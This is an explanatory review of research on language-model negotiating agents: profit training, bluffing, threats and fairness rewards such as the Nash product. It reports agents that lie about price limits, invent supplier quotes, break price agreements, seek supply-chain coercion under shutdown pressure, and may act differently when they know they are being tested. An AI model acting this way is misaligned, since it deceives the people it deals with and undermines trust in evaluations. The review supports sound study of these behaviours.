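A model trained on all six tasks in turn averaged 0.627 when the researchers chose an order that took these effects into account, and 0.562 when they deliberately chose a bad one. The order matters because later training can erase earlier habits or build on them. This might apply to threats too, so an agent tested only after the task that taught it to threaten could behave differently by the end of training.

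Higher scores may also depend on the partner. The 2.3-billion-parameter seller trained at ten times the standard rate improved by 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, a newer relative of its practice partners. Against Claude Sonnet 5, from a different developer, its score fell by 0.012, which could be due to chance. In its failed talks, it repeated the same refusal in all twelve of its turns. Like the 2017 agents, it had learned a stubbornness that suited its practice partners, but its wording was more polite, with more than half of its messages beginning "I appreciate".

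### Training against threats from the other side

The trained buyer scored 0.50 against the seller that Liu and colleagues told to insult and threaten it. gpt-5.4-high-reasoning scored 0.13 in the paper's main comparison and 0.23 in its appendix, so the trained buyer scored at least twice as high by either figure. Training on payoffs had made the buyer harder to intimidate, or at least harder to talk into a bad price.

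But the trained buyer had scored 0.77 against the ordinary seller, so the seller's hostility did lower its score. Subtracting the buyer's average score from the share of talks that ended in a deal gives roughly the seller's average share of the surplus. Against the trained buyer, the ordinary seller got about 15 per cent and the hostile one about 23 per cent. The true figure for the hostile seller might be as high as 37 per cent, because the paper gives 0.50 both as the buyer's average score and as its average share in completed deals, and these can't both be right when 27 per cent of talks failed. Against gpt-5.4-high-reasoning, hostility brought the seller no clear gain.

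A seller rewarded for its payoff and trained against this buyer might therefore learn to be hostile, but not necessarily to threaten. A seller told only to be stubborn and refuse almost every offer got between 28 and 35 per cent, about as much as the hostile one. The hostile seller's instructions also combined threats with insults and general rudeness, so the test can't isolate the effect of the threats.

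### Looking for threats

The full conversation that Liu and colleagues print for their trained buyer contains no threat of harm. The messages that Hua and colleagues quote from trained agents are demands, refusals and final offers. The car seller proposes a trade in its message, and the stroller-bag seller states a price limit in its two messages. Researchers describe only the hostile sellers as using threats, and those sellers had instructions to do so.

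Reading a handful of conversations can't rule out an uncommon tactic. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* describes a plan to read five conversations for each trained model in each group of business domains, which is better than relying on scores. But even if 45 conversations contained no threats, the true rate could still be as high as 6 per cent. To detect a rise from one threat in a thousand conversations to one in a hundred, a researcher would have to search thousands of conversations.

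None of the four experiments used a measure suited to detecting threats. They measured prices, deals, formatting errors and conversation length, and Hua and colleagues also counted firm and courteous phrases. A count of firm phrases would include ordinary final offers and could miss threats worded as polite hints.

### Why overt threats may be missing

If threats really were rare, one likely reason is that the agents had little to threaten with. Their formal moves only let them trade, refuse and, in some cases, leave. They could still threaten harm in their messages, as the lamp buyer did with false reviews, but the other side would lose nothing by ignoring such threats. A practice partner that reasons about its own profit, as the cologne seller did, might well ignore them.

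The models' earlier training may also have made threats too rare to reinforce. Liu and colleagues ran 30,720 practice talks, 512 for each of 60 updates. If the untrained buyer made a threat in one talk in a thousand, training would have included about 31 threats. At one in a hundred thousand, training would probably have included none, and the reward could not have reinforced them, however well they would have worked.

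This matters more than any direct pressure to stay polite. Liu and colleagues set no penalty for drifting from the original model's habits, so their buyer could become rude if rudeness got it better deals. The contract sellers did have such a penalty. Hua and colleagues' agents often became more courteous even though their rewards didn't depend on courtesy, so polite messages may have led to better deals, or they may only have appeared in the same conversations as other tactics that worked.

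Low offers and bluffs may have left the buyer little to gain from threats. By the end of training, Liu and colleagues' buyer was getting 84 per cent of the surplus in completed deals. If a successful threat raised this to 100 per cent but a refused one ended the talks, the buyer would gain on average only if more than 84 per cent of its threats succeeded. Earlier in training, when its share was closer to 24 per cent, it could have gained much more from threats and risked less. But lowering its opening offer was an easier way to improve, and the model could already do that.

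The fixed practice partners could have kept rewarding threats by giving in to them, or discouraged threats by refusing. None of the researchers reports testing before training whether the partners gave in. Fixed partners that don't make threats also give the agent no threats to copy or practice answering.

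## What language-model negotiators do without bargaining training

The language models that researchers trained on deal payoffs in 2026 began as general assistants, and most of their practice partners were general assistants too. How such assistants bargain without this training affects which tactics the reward can reinforce and whether a partner would give in to a threat made early in training.

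### Insulting and begging

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had copies of GPT-4 play three bargaining games against each other. In some games they told the second player to be "cunning and sly" and to insult and humiliate its opponent. In others they told it to fake desperation and beg. The first player had no such instructions.

In one game, the first player held $100 and the two players had several turns to agree on a split. If they failed, both got nothing. Without a persona, the second player almost never got more than half. When it used insults, it got the larger share in 82 per cent of the games that had a winner, but that figure excludes failed talks, many of which the insults caused. The insulting player averaged about $49, much the same as the polite one.

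One insulting player dismissed an offer of $50 as "barely an improvement", demanded at least $70 and ended up with $65. If it got $65 in every deal, it would need deals in about 75 per cent of its games to average $49. The insults would then have lowered the other player's average from roughly $50 to about $26 without raising the insulter's own.

Begging worked better, raising payoffs by 20 per cent against an ordinary GPT-4. It was deceptive, because the agents were told to fake desperation. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) has a similar persona and includes the line "I can't go lower without defaulting on my loans."

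Tactics that fail on average can still work against a particular partner. *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024) found that agreeable agents earned the most overall but that less agreeable ones could exploit them. Warm agents can therefore do better across many varied partners, as they did in Vaccaro's negotiations, while a tough agent gains from each warm partner. An agent that trains with a single agreeable assistant would encounter only the second effect.

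Bianchi and colleagues also tested how GPT-4 responds to a final offer. In the one-round version of the game, it accepted almost every split that gave it anything. It sometimes named the game in its reasoning, so it may have been following the textbook answer. When the researchers added another turn, it refused low offers more often, although accepting was still the better choice.

### How current models respond to pressure

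Newer models bargain better, but the other side's wording still affects them. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate prices with a scripted opponent. Formulas set the opponent's prices and determined when it would accept or leave. A language model then put each decision into words without changing it.

Twelve of the 13 models reached a deal in more than 90 per cent of the talks where one was possible, but their shares of the surplus varied widely. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9 per cent of its possible deals and got 52 per cent of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3 per cent and got 69 per cent. The weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, got 19 per cent. A simple rule that conceded 1 per cent of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer got 27 per cent.

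Most models did worst against an opponent that bargained hard and sent pressing messages, but that result doesn't show how much the wording mattered. A comparison of other opponents is more informative because some used language that reflected how tough they were and others used language that revealed nothing about it. All 13 models got a smaller share, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, when the language reflected toughness, even though the extra information should have helped them. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly wording drew excessive concessions and that pressing wording made the models' bargaining erratic.

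With a lamp surplus of 20, the largest of these losses would be about $1.26. That is small for one sale, but reinforcement learning can pick up small, consistent differences over thousands of conversations. Other studies, reviewed in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), similarly found that people can exploit models by being persistent and that models tend to concede where a person would hold out.

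Models are better at working out what the other side wants than at using that knowledge. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of a large Qwen3 model negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. When the researchers gave the seller a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the seller's average payoff fell by 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the buyer's rose by 0.069. The seller often described the buyer's wishes correctly in its private reasoning, but used the information to please the buyer and asked for little in return.

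An agent could use the same knowledge to choose an effective threat. These models already find out what the other side cares about, so training with a payoff reward would only have to change what they do with that information.

However, an agent rewarded for bargaining success could first find easier ways to gain than making threats. The final price of a car depended far more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. An agent can exploit this by opening with an extreme offer, as the trained buyers and sellers learned to do.

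### Bluffing before and after profit training

Language models mislead each other about their price limits even without bargaining training. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. The buyer and seller had up to six rounds, and in each round they named prices simultaneously and sent each other a message. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

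In some negotiations, one side knew both reservation values and the other knew only a range for its opponent's value. GPT-5.2 then rated how honest the informed side had been about its own limit. A score of 0 meant an outright lie, 1 meant a misleading but technically true claim, and 4 meant complete openness. In one conversation, a seller who could accept as little as $1.29 for a bag of rice called $1.95 a "fair price".

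The table shows how the informed side did. Shares count failed talks as 0.

| Model | Informed seller's share of surplus | Informed seller's honesty | Informed buyer's share of surplus | Informed buyer's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 1.09 | 31.8% | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 1.04 | 35.1% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 1.20 | 36.9% | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 1.13 | 33.4% | 1.26 |
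| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7% | 1.25 | 34.5% | 1.23 |

The uninformed side believed these claims slightly more than it doubted them, but it still got most of the surplus. In about two thirds of talks, it opened with a price beyond what the other side could accept. The informed side, apparently knowing that a deal was possible, conceded until the two sides reached one. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed side's ignorance to a commitment, because it made that side hold a tough position. A model played both sides in every talk, so a different opponent might have exploited the uninformed side's ignorance.

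*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models also invented outside options, or alternatives to the deal, OpenAI's o4-mini most of all. These models already bluff, so rewarding them for higher payoffs could simply make bluffing more frequent.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward equal to its share of the surplus, then compared it with the untrained model on identical scenarios. Training as a buyer lowered its honesty by 0.35 points, and training as a seller lowered it by up to 0.72. The trained model got better prices in both roles. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by trading.

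This is stronger evidence than the feigned interest reported in 2017, because it compares honesty before and after training. Honesty also fell at price levels the model had not trained on, and when a second model judged it. But the result comes from one small model with its private reasoning switched off.

The researchers then removed the messages and left only the prices. The trained buyer's advantage almost disappeared, which suggests it depended on what the buyer said. The trained seller kept its high prices, but in one test the share of talks ending in a deal fell from 63 to 2.5 per cent.

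The honesty scores cover only claims about price limits, so these results don't show whether training made threats more common.

### Aggressive instructions among colleagues

In Anthropic's office marketplace, asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on whether an item sold or on the price sellers got. Buyers who asked for this paid 56 cents more on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

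The employees chose their own instructions, so those who asked their agents to be aggressive may have differed from the rest in other ways. Their requests were also fairly mild. One employee told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", which is hard bargaining without a threat. Anthropic also says it did not make the marketplace especially competitive.

The choice of model had a clearer effect. In two of the four versions of the market, Anthropic assigned employees at random to Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

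One buyer's agent, playing a cowboy down on his luck, pleaded for a bike so he could stop walking. The buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller, and $38 for the same bike when Haiku did.

The employees didn't notice the difference. They rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. If a stronger agent had won its better terms by threatening an employee's agent, the employee would probably have had to read the messages to find out.

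### Running a vending machine for a year

An agent running a business can hurt others in more ways than one selling a lamp, such as by withholding stock, breaking agreements or starting a price war. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. In the competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

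In Arena tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, agents were told that "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" and that the others would be shut down, according to the online profile *Andon Labs*. Agents also face dishonest simulated suppliers, which Futurism reports may try to exploit them.

Most of the reported misconduct is deception. According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 won a 40 per cent price cut by telling a supplier that it ordered 500 units a month exclusively from them, though it had bought from competitors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how a later model, Claude Fable 5, bluffed by inventing a distributor with a lower price.

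Agents also broke commitments to each other. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15 and then charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Reece (2026). In the same competition, Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Claude Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it.

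In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported that the three new models did not collude on prices but all deceived suppliers. The table lists some models' average earnings when playing alone, along with conduct reported in either version of the test.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct toward suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
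| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented better offers from other suppliers |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories and misrepresented agreed terms |

It is hard to tell from such results whether ruthlessness earns an agent more money. Andon Labs reports Opus 5's balance of $11,182 for games it played alone, with no rivals to betray, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) links that balance to its misconduct in a competitive game.

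Honest agents did better than dishonest ones in some comparisons and worse in others. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Its source was Sam Altman, who heads the company that makes GPT-5.5 and was citing Andon Labs' results. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception of this kind by Opus 4.8, which earned less than its predecessors. A model can also earn more by choosing stock and setting prices better, whatever it tells its suppliers.

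### Reported threats

The reported behavior closest to threats involves control over a competitor's supplies. The profile *Andon Labs* lists "supply chain coercion" among the unusual acts of an early version of Mythos Preview, which made a competitor depend on it as a wholesale customer. In its tests, Andon Labs found this version "substantially more aggressive" than Opus 4.6. Fable 5 later planned to make a competitor dependent in the same way. It wrote that it would profit while "locking him into a dependent relationship", and it planned to use its position as supplier to dictate his prices.

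An agent can gain leverage by making a rival dependent on it. This becomes a threat when the agent says something like "Raise your prices or I'll stop your deliveries." The absence test is easier to apply here than to the pump manufacturer and its valve, because the rival was already in business before the agent offered to supply it. If the rival dropped its other suppliers to accept the offer, suddenly cutting it off would leave it worse off than if the agent had never approached it.

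The willingness test could give a different result. The two machines compete for the same customers, so the agent might gain more from its rival's empty shelves than it would lose in wholesale profits. If so, it would want to cut off supplies anyway, and Schelling would call the statement a warning.

Opus 5 took a milder approach. TechFeed reports that it started wholesaling without being told to and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. A rival that refused would go without the discount. Taken alone, this is a conditional offer, although it is also a way to fix prices.

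*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 "slipped threats into business emails". Journalists use the word "threats" broadly, so the emails could have threatened anything from sabotage to a change of supplier.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. Andon Labs supplied the human labour. After a dispute, Claude complained to Andon's management about an employee. Futurism wrote that it also "threatened" to consider other service providers, though finding another provider is an outside option. Claude also claimed to have visited Andon's headquarters at the address of the Simpsons' house, so confusion may explain its behaviour better than strategy does.

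These accounts show that agents told to make money sometimes seek power over others, but none includes a rate of threats per conversation. The incidents are also selected, and the most striking ones are the most likely to be reported in the news.

### Instruction, imitation or reward

Companies don't publish the full training of their leading models, so at least three explanations for this conduct remain possible.

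Instructions that tell an agent to make as much money as it can, and that the losers will be shut down, give it a reason to use any tactic that works. The agent's circumstances may matter too. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents and found that losing money can lead an agent to choose different tools, often harmful ones. They repeated the tests in December 2026 with 16 newer models. Their finding fits the earlier calculation that a threat is more attractive to a party with little to lose.

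Imitation of human text is another likely cause. Buyers have long invented better quotes, and models have read many accounts of them doing so. This could explain why agents choose this bluff so often, even in short games that don't mention shutdown. It explains less well why Opus 4.8 stopped deceiving suppliers and Fable 5 started again, since both had presumably read much the same text.

Those changes suggest that later training makes a difference. Companies use reinforcement learning to make models succeed at many kinds of tasks, which could teach a model to pursue a goal by whatever means work. The experiment with Qwen3-8B shows that a reward for profit can reduce honesty in this way. But Opus 4.8 may have behaved better because Anthropic gave it more safety training, and Fable 5 may differ in size and data as well as in rewards.

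The company that made a model could separate these causes by running the same simulated year with versions saved before and after reinforcement learning. It would run each version with and without the line about shutting down the losers, and count the threats in each run. If threats rose only after reinforcement learning, imitation alone could not explain the increase. To attribute the increase to a payoff reward in particular, the company would also have to train another copy without that reward.

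The models may also have known they were in a simulation. Shortly before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. According to TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs responds that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a test from a real business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents now compete for profit with real businesses, including one that prints funeral programmes, so an invented quote could mislead an actual supplier.

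## Rewards for joint welfare, fairness and the Nash product

Developers can give an agent an incentive to consider the other party's outcome by including both parties' payoffs in its reward. Experiments since 2018 show that this changes how agents bargain, but researchers have not reported whether it changes how often they threaten. We therefore have to infer the effect on threats from the reward formulas.

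### What each reward does to a threat

In the earlier split of 10, A threatened to give up 1 to make B lose 4, and the deal moved from 5 each to 6.5 for A and 3.5 for B. The table shows A's score under six rewards, where uA and uB are the two payoffs and no deal is worth 0 to each party.

| Reward | Formula | Even split | B gives way | A carries out the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | uA | 5 | 6.5 | −1 |
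| Joint welfare | uA + uB | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| Half weight on B | uA + 0.5 × uB | 7.5 | 8.25 | −3 |
| Penalty on inequality | uA − 0.6 × the gap between uA and uB | 5 | 4.7 | −2.8 |
| Worse-off party's payoff | the smaller of uA and uB | 5 | 3.5 | −4 |
| Nash product | uA × uB | 25 | 22.75 | 4 (an error, explained below) |

Joint welfare is 10 however the parties divide it. Under this reward, A gains nothing from a threat that works and loses 15 from one it carries out, so even a small risk of refusal makes threatening a bad policy. But if B always gives way, or if A never follows through and the talks resume, the reward doesn't discourage threats. It can even encourage them. Suppose A values a hat at 8, B values it at 2, and B won't part with it. A threat that makes B hand it over raises joint welfare by 6.

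A weighted reward, uA + w × uB, covers the range between selfishness (w = 0) and joint welfare (w = 1). If A carries out refused threats, threatening pays only when B gives way more often than

(6 + 9w) / (7.5 + 7.5w)

This is 80 per cent for a selfish agent, 93 per cent at a weight of 0.5 and 100 per cent at a weight of 1. If refused threats cause no losses, any weight below 1 still leaves A better off when B gives way.

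With an inequality penalty, each unit that moves from B to A raises A's payoff by 1 and, once A is ahead, widens the gap between them by 2. If the penalty is more than 0.5 per unit of the gap, A scores lower by taking more than half. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the penalty at about 0.54 for the language model Gemma in an ultimatum game. At that penalty, A would score 4.87 from the successful threat and 5 from the even split.

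The same penalty can make an agent that has fallen behind more dangerous. Suppose A has 2, B has 8, and A can still give up 1 to make B lose 4. With a penalty of 0.6, doing so would raise A's score from −1.6 to −0.8. A selfish agent would have no reason to carry out a threat to do this, but A would, so B should take the threat seriously.

The worse-off party's payoff and the Nash product both fall when B gives in to a threat, so rewarding A for either one discourages even threats that don't lower A's own payoff. But if A carries out the threat, both payoffs are negative, and the Nash product is −1 times −4, or 4, which is higher than the 0 for no deal. A developer using the Nash product therefore has to assign a low score whenever either party ends up worse off than with no deal.

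All of this assumes that the parties would have split the 10 evenly without a threat. If A would otherwise have received 3 and B 7, a threat that changed the split to 4.5 and 5.5 would raise the Nash product from 21 to 24.75, help the worse-off party and narrow the gap between them. Rewards for fair results can therefore reinforce threats that make a deal fairer.

### Fair compared with what?

The full Nash product is (uA − dA)(uB − dB), where dA and dB are the payoffs at the disagreement point. The table above sets both to 0. If A's threat moves the disagreement point to (−1, −4), the even split of 5 each scores 6 × 9 = 54, but the deal A gets by threatening, 6.5 for A and 3.5 for B, scores 7.5 × 7.5 = 56.25. Rewarding the smaller of the two gains over the disagreement point also favours the threatened deal, because the smaller gain rises from 6 to 7.5.

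A developer who calculates the disagreement point from the parties' threats would therefore teach A to threaten, even though the reward is meant to promote fairness. In a simulation, the simplest remedy is to record each party's no-deal payoff before the first message and keep it fixed. Harm that A threatens later then doesn't affect which deal counts as fair. This works for a lamp sale. For the valve supplier and the pump manufacturer, the developer would have to choose a starting point, just as a labeller would when applying the absence test.

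*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, an online essay by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, describes how bargainers can profit when threats set the disagreement point. If one party gains an option that costs it nothing and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first party can demand $500 not to use it. Bargainers then have a reason to keep inventing worse harms, even if they never carry them out.

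Diffractor suggests allowing only fallbacks that each party would actually choose, given the other's fallback. A would rather do nothing than carry out its threat, so the disagreement point stays at (0, 0). This builds Schelling's willingness test into the definition of a fair deal. However, many situations have several such fallbacks, and Diffractor offers no principled way to choose among them. An agent could also benefit from coming to prefer harming the other party, because it would then actually choose to do so.

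Ray and Vohra (2024) study groups whose members can break away and make their own deal. Their solution rules out deals that give a group less than it could get by leaving, but it doesn't subtract that amount from the payoffs as it would a disagreement point. Outside options similarly acted as a minimum in the experiment by Binmore and colleagues. Under this rule, A's threat would not change the split of 10, because B's 5 is already more than B would get by refusing.

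A later proposal, the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), averages the results of two hypothetical cases in which each party in turn moves first and pays the other just enough to cooperate. When A moves first, it can extract the largest total the two could produce, minus the most B could get by acting in its own interest. Suppose A has a button that destroys 4 of B's payoff whatever B does. Pressing it lowers both the largest total and B's best payoff by 4, so A can't extract more.

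When A and B divide a fixed sum, the ROSE value is halfway between the best deal A could get and the best deal B could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. The table compares it with the other approaches, listing A's share first.

| Approach | A threatens to pay 1 to cost B 4 | A could get 3 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement point includes threats | 6.5 and 3.5 | 6.5 and 3.5 |
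| Only fallbacks the parties would really choose | 5 and 5 | 6.5 and 3.5 |
| Threats and outside options only set minimums | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| ROSE value, with only the 10 to divide | 5 and 5 | 6.5 and 3.5 |

The ROSE value does not fully protect against threats. If B can also pay A from its own funds, A's threat raises A's maximum demand from 10 to 14 and B's only to 11, so the halfway point is again 6.5 for A and 3.5 for B. Threats usually involve harm that depends on B's refusal, which is harder to neutralize than harm that A inflicts regardless.

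### Training for points, fairness or conversation

Besides the points-trained agents, which insisted on one offer until people gave up, He and colleagues trained agents on two other rewards, with the same penalty for failing to agree. One reward fell as the gap between the two parties' scores grew, and the other was the number of messages in the conversation.

The table shows how one of their designs performed when bargaining with people in the 2017 "Deal or No Deal" game and over used goods. For used goods, the score is 1 at the agent's target price, 0 at the midpoint between the two sides' targets and −1 at the other side's target.

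| Trained for | Used goods: deals | Used goods: agent's score | Deal or No Deal: deals | Deal or No Deal: agent's and person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 22% | 1.00 | 38% | 3.3 and 2.3 |
| Fairness | 68% | −0.28 | 77% | 4.2 and 5.4 |
| Long conversations | 40% | 0.89 | 54% | 2.5 and 3.1 |

The fairness reward led to far more deals, but the agent got worse terms than the people it dealt with. For a television listed at $275 with a buyer's target of $192, the fair price by this measure is $233.50, and a buyer scoring −0.28 would pay about $245. The agent probably did worse partly because it tended to wait for the other side's first offer, which presumably favoured that side.

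The agent rewarded for long conversations got almost as good a price for used goods as the one rewarded for points. It prolonged the talks by asking questions and putting off a formal offer. In one conversation, it kept proposing $36 for a fitness tracker after the seller said no. An agent can thus learn to hold out without being rewarded for its own payoff.

### Agents that share a reward

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, paired agents to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Selfish agents received their own payoff as a reward, and prosocial agents received the sum of both payoffs. In some versions the agents could see each other's proposals, and in others they could exchange strings of symbols that had no meaning at first.

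When agents could communicate only through the symbols, prosocial pairs obtained 99 per cent of the largest possible joint payoff, compared with 75 per cent for selfish pairs. The prosocial agents had invented a simple code, from which a separate program could identify the second agent's private values 81 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The selfish agents revealed almost nothing in their messages and mostly took turns claiming everything.

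Prosocial pairs still reached 95 per cent without communication, so most of their advantage came from not competing. Two agents that receive the same reward have no reason to threaten each other over who gets what. They also get no practice with a partner who wants something different.

### The Nash product against people

In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) used the Nash product to plan moves in "Deal or No Deal". Before each offer, their agents simulated ways the game could continue and scored the results. An ordinary agent would score them by its own payoff, but some of these agents used the product of both players' payoffs. The agents learned by playing against other programs, without human data.

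Li and colleagues trained more than 100 agents with different methods and chose five to play against people, who earned money for each point.

| Agent | Value used in planning | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | No planning | 6.50 | 5.86 |
| Competitive 1 | Own payoff adjusted for inequality | 5.49 | 5.14 |
| Competitive 2 | Own payoff | 5.54 | 6.00 |
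| Cooperative | Nash product | 6.17 | 6.71 |
| Fair | Nash product | 5.98 | 7.39 |

Pairs of people averaged 6.93 each, for a joint total of 13.86. Only the fair agent came close to that joint welfare, with a total of 13.37. It also had the highest Nash product of the five.

The labels describe how the agents behaved when they played each other. The "fair" agent had produced the most equal results in those games, but with people it produced the largest gap, 1.41 points in the people's favor. One of the two most competitive agents had taken inequality into account in its planning. So the value an agent maximizes can be a poor guide to how fairly it will treat a new partner.

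The experiment supports the Nash product as a way to find good deals. It doesn't test whether the product discourages threats, because the agents exchanged only offers and both sides always got 0 without a deal.

### Joint rewards for language models

*FairMarket-RL* (2025) adds fairness scores to the profits of simulated traders. After each round of trading, a language model gives two scores from 0 to 1, one for fairness to buyers and one for fairness between sellers. The weight on these scores rises gradually from zero to its full value during training.

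A fairness bonus of this kind has a maximum size. If that maximum were 1, a seller would still gain from a threat that added 1.5 to its profit, even if its fairness score fell to 0.

*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains language models to deliberate toward a shared answer and gives them no reward if they fail to agree. About 3 per cent of the training conversations ended without agreement. These scored on average 1.69 standard deviations below their group's mean, so each one had a strong effect on training. Withholding the reward discourages threats that prevent agreement, but it also discourages firm refusals. A conversation in which one side gives in to a threat still counts as an agreement.

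### Selfish agents and fair partners

Fair agents may be easy to exploit. Cao and colleagues trained a selfish agent with a mixed group of ten partners, then tested it with the prosocial ones. It obtained between 76 and 100 per cent of its maximum possible reward, and always at least 95 per cent when it could tell its partners apart. By comparison, two selfish agents exchanging proposals each received a little over half.

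The joint-welfare reward makes giving in to threats hard to avoid. Suppose B is rewarded for the sum of both agents' payoffs and A demands all 10. B scores 10 if it gives in and 0 if it refuses, or −5 if A carries out its threat. An agent trained this way has little reason to threaten, but it is an ideal target for threats. The Nash product makes B resist a demand for everything, since giving in would score 0. But B would still accept 3.5 if it believed the alternative was harm.

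Gemma showed a similar combination in the ultimatum game. It was reluctant to keep an unfair advantage but accepted any positive offer. People usually dislike being behind more than being ahead, but Gemma showed the opposite pattern. A selfish agent trained against such a model could learn that unfair demands work.

### When fair agents disagree

Agents that want a fair deal can still fail to reach one. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) use a game in which two players choose between Bach and Stravinsky concerts. If both choose Bach, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing.

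Joint welfare is higher at Bach, with a total of 5 against 4 at Stravinsky, but the worse-off player gets more at Stravinsky. Tossing a coin to choose the concert gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, and their product, 4.5, is the largest possible. A reward calculated separately after each game would not reflect this advantage, because the product is 4 at either concert. An agent committed to joint welfare and one committed to helping the worse-off player could each make a reasonable choice, insist on different concerts and both get nothing.

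Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. Pairs that had learned the same idea of fairness did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs that had learned different ideas did much worse. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, one agent sometimes mistook its partner's attempt to equalize their rewards for cheating and punished the partner. Giving fair agents the means to punish could therefore cause conflicts between them.

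The researchers' remedy was an agent that accepts several ideas of fairness. It punishes its partner only after checking that the partner isn't following another acceptable rule. Such agents failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable rule in common. But a flexible agent can be exploited too, because a partner that accepts only one rule will always get that rule.

Language models already differ from people in how strictly they enforce fairness. *Outraged AI* (2025) let people and four language models pay to punish unequal splits. People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models' punishment jumped when the split moved from 15 and 15 to 16 and 14, then stayed high, and the cost of punishing affected their decisions less than it affected people's. An agent built on such a model could turn a small disagreement about fairness into a costly dispute.

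*Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that people and models were both most likely to call a division fair if nobody preferred another person's share, and less likely if each person only got a proportional share by their own valuation. This agreement could help agents settle on a common standard for dividing goods, but when the only issue is price, each side will usually prefer the other's position.

### Comparing different people's payoffs

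A developer needs a common scale to add two payoffs. If the seller's payoff is in dollars and the buyer's is in cents, the sum gives the buyer's interests a hundred times too much weight. The Nash product avoids this because changing one party's units multiplies every deal's score by the same number, which leaves the ranking of deals unchanged. Stastny and colleagues note that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same advantage. It gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

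Outside a game, a gain of $500 might matter far more to a freelancer than to the company hiring them, and the Nash product does not reflect that difference. The experiments mostly avoid this problem. In "Deal or No Deal", for example, the whole collection of items is worth 10 points to each player.

In training, the program also knows both parties' private payoffs. After release, the agent has to estimate the other party's payoffs, and that party may have a reason to mislead it. Feigned desperation has worked on an ordinary GPT-4, and an agent trained to care about the other side might be easier to fool.

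### Does the user want a fair agent?

Someone who hires a lawyer to negotiate doesn't expect the lawyer to give the other side's interests equal weight. An accommodating agent can serve its user badly. In the calendar task used by Hua and colleagues, a model trained on a different task arranged a meeting in 92 per cent of games but left its user with a payoff of zero in 63 per cent. After the model was trained on its own payoff in this task, the share of games with a meeting fell to 74 per cent and the share with a zero payoff fell to 35 per cent.

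However, a fair agent isn't always worse for its user. In another of He and colleagues' designs, the fairness-trained agent scored 5.7 points in "Deal or No Deal", while the agent trained for points scored 2.9 because most of its talks failed. DeepMind's fair agent scored slightly more than both competitive agents, although the differences could be due to chance. The comparison could turn out differently with selfish agents that are better at closing deals, such as the DeepMind agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

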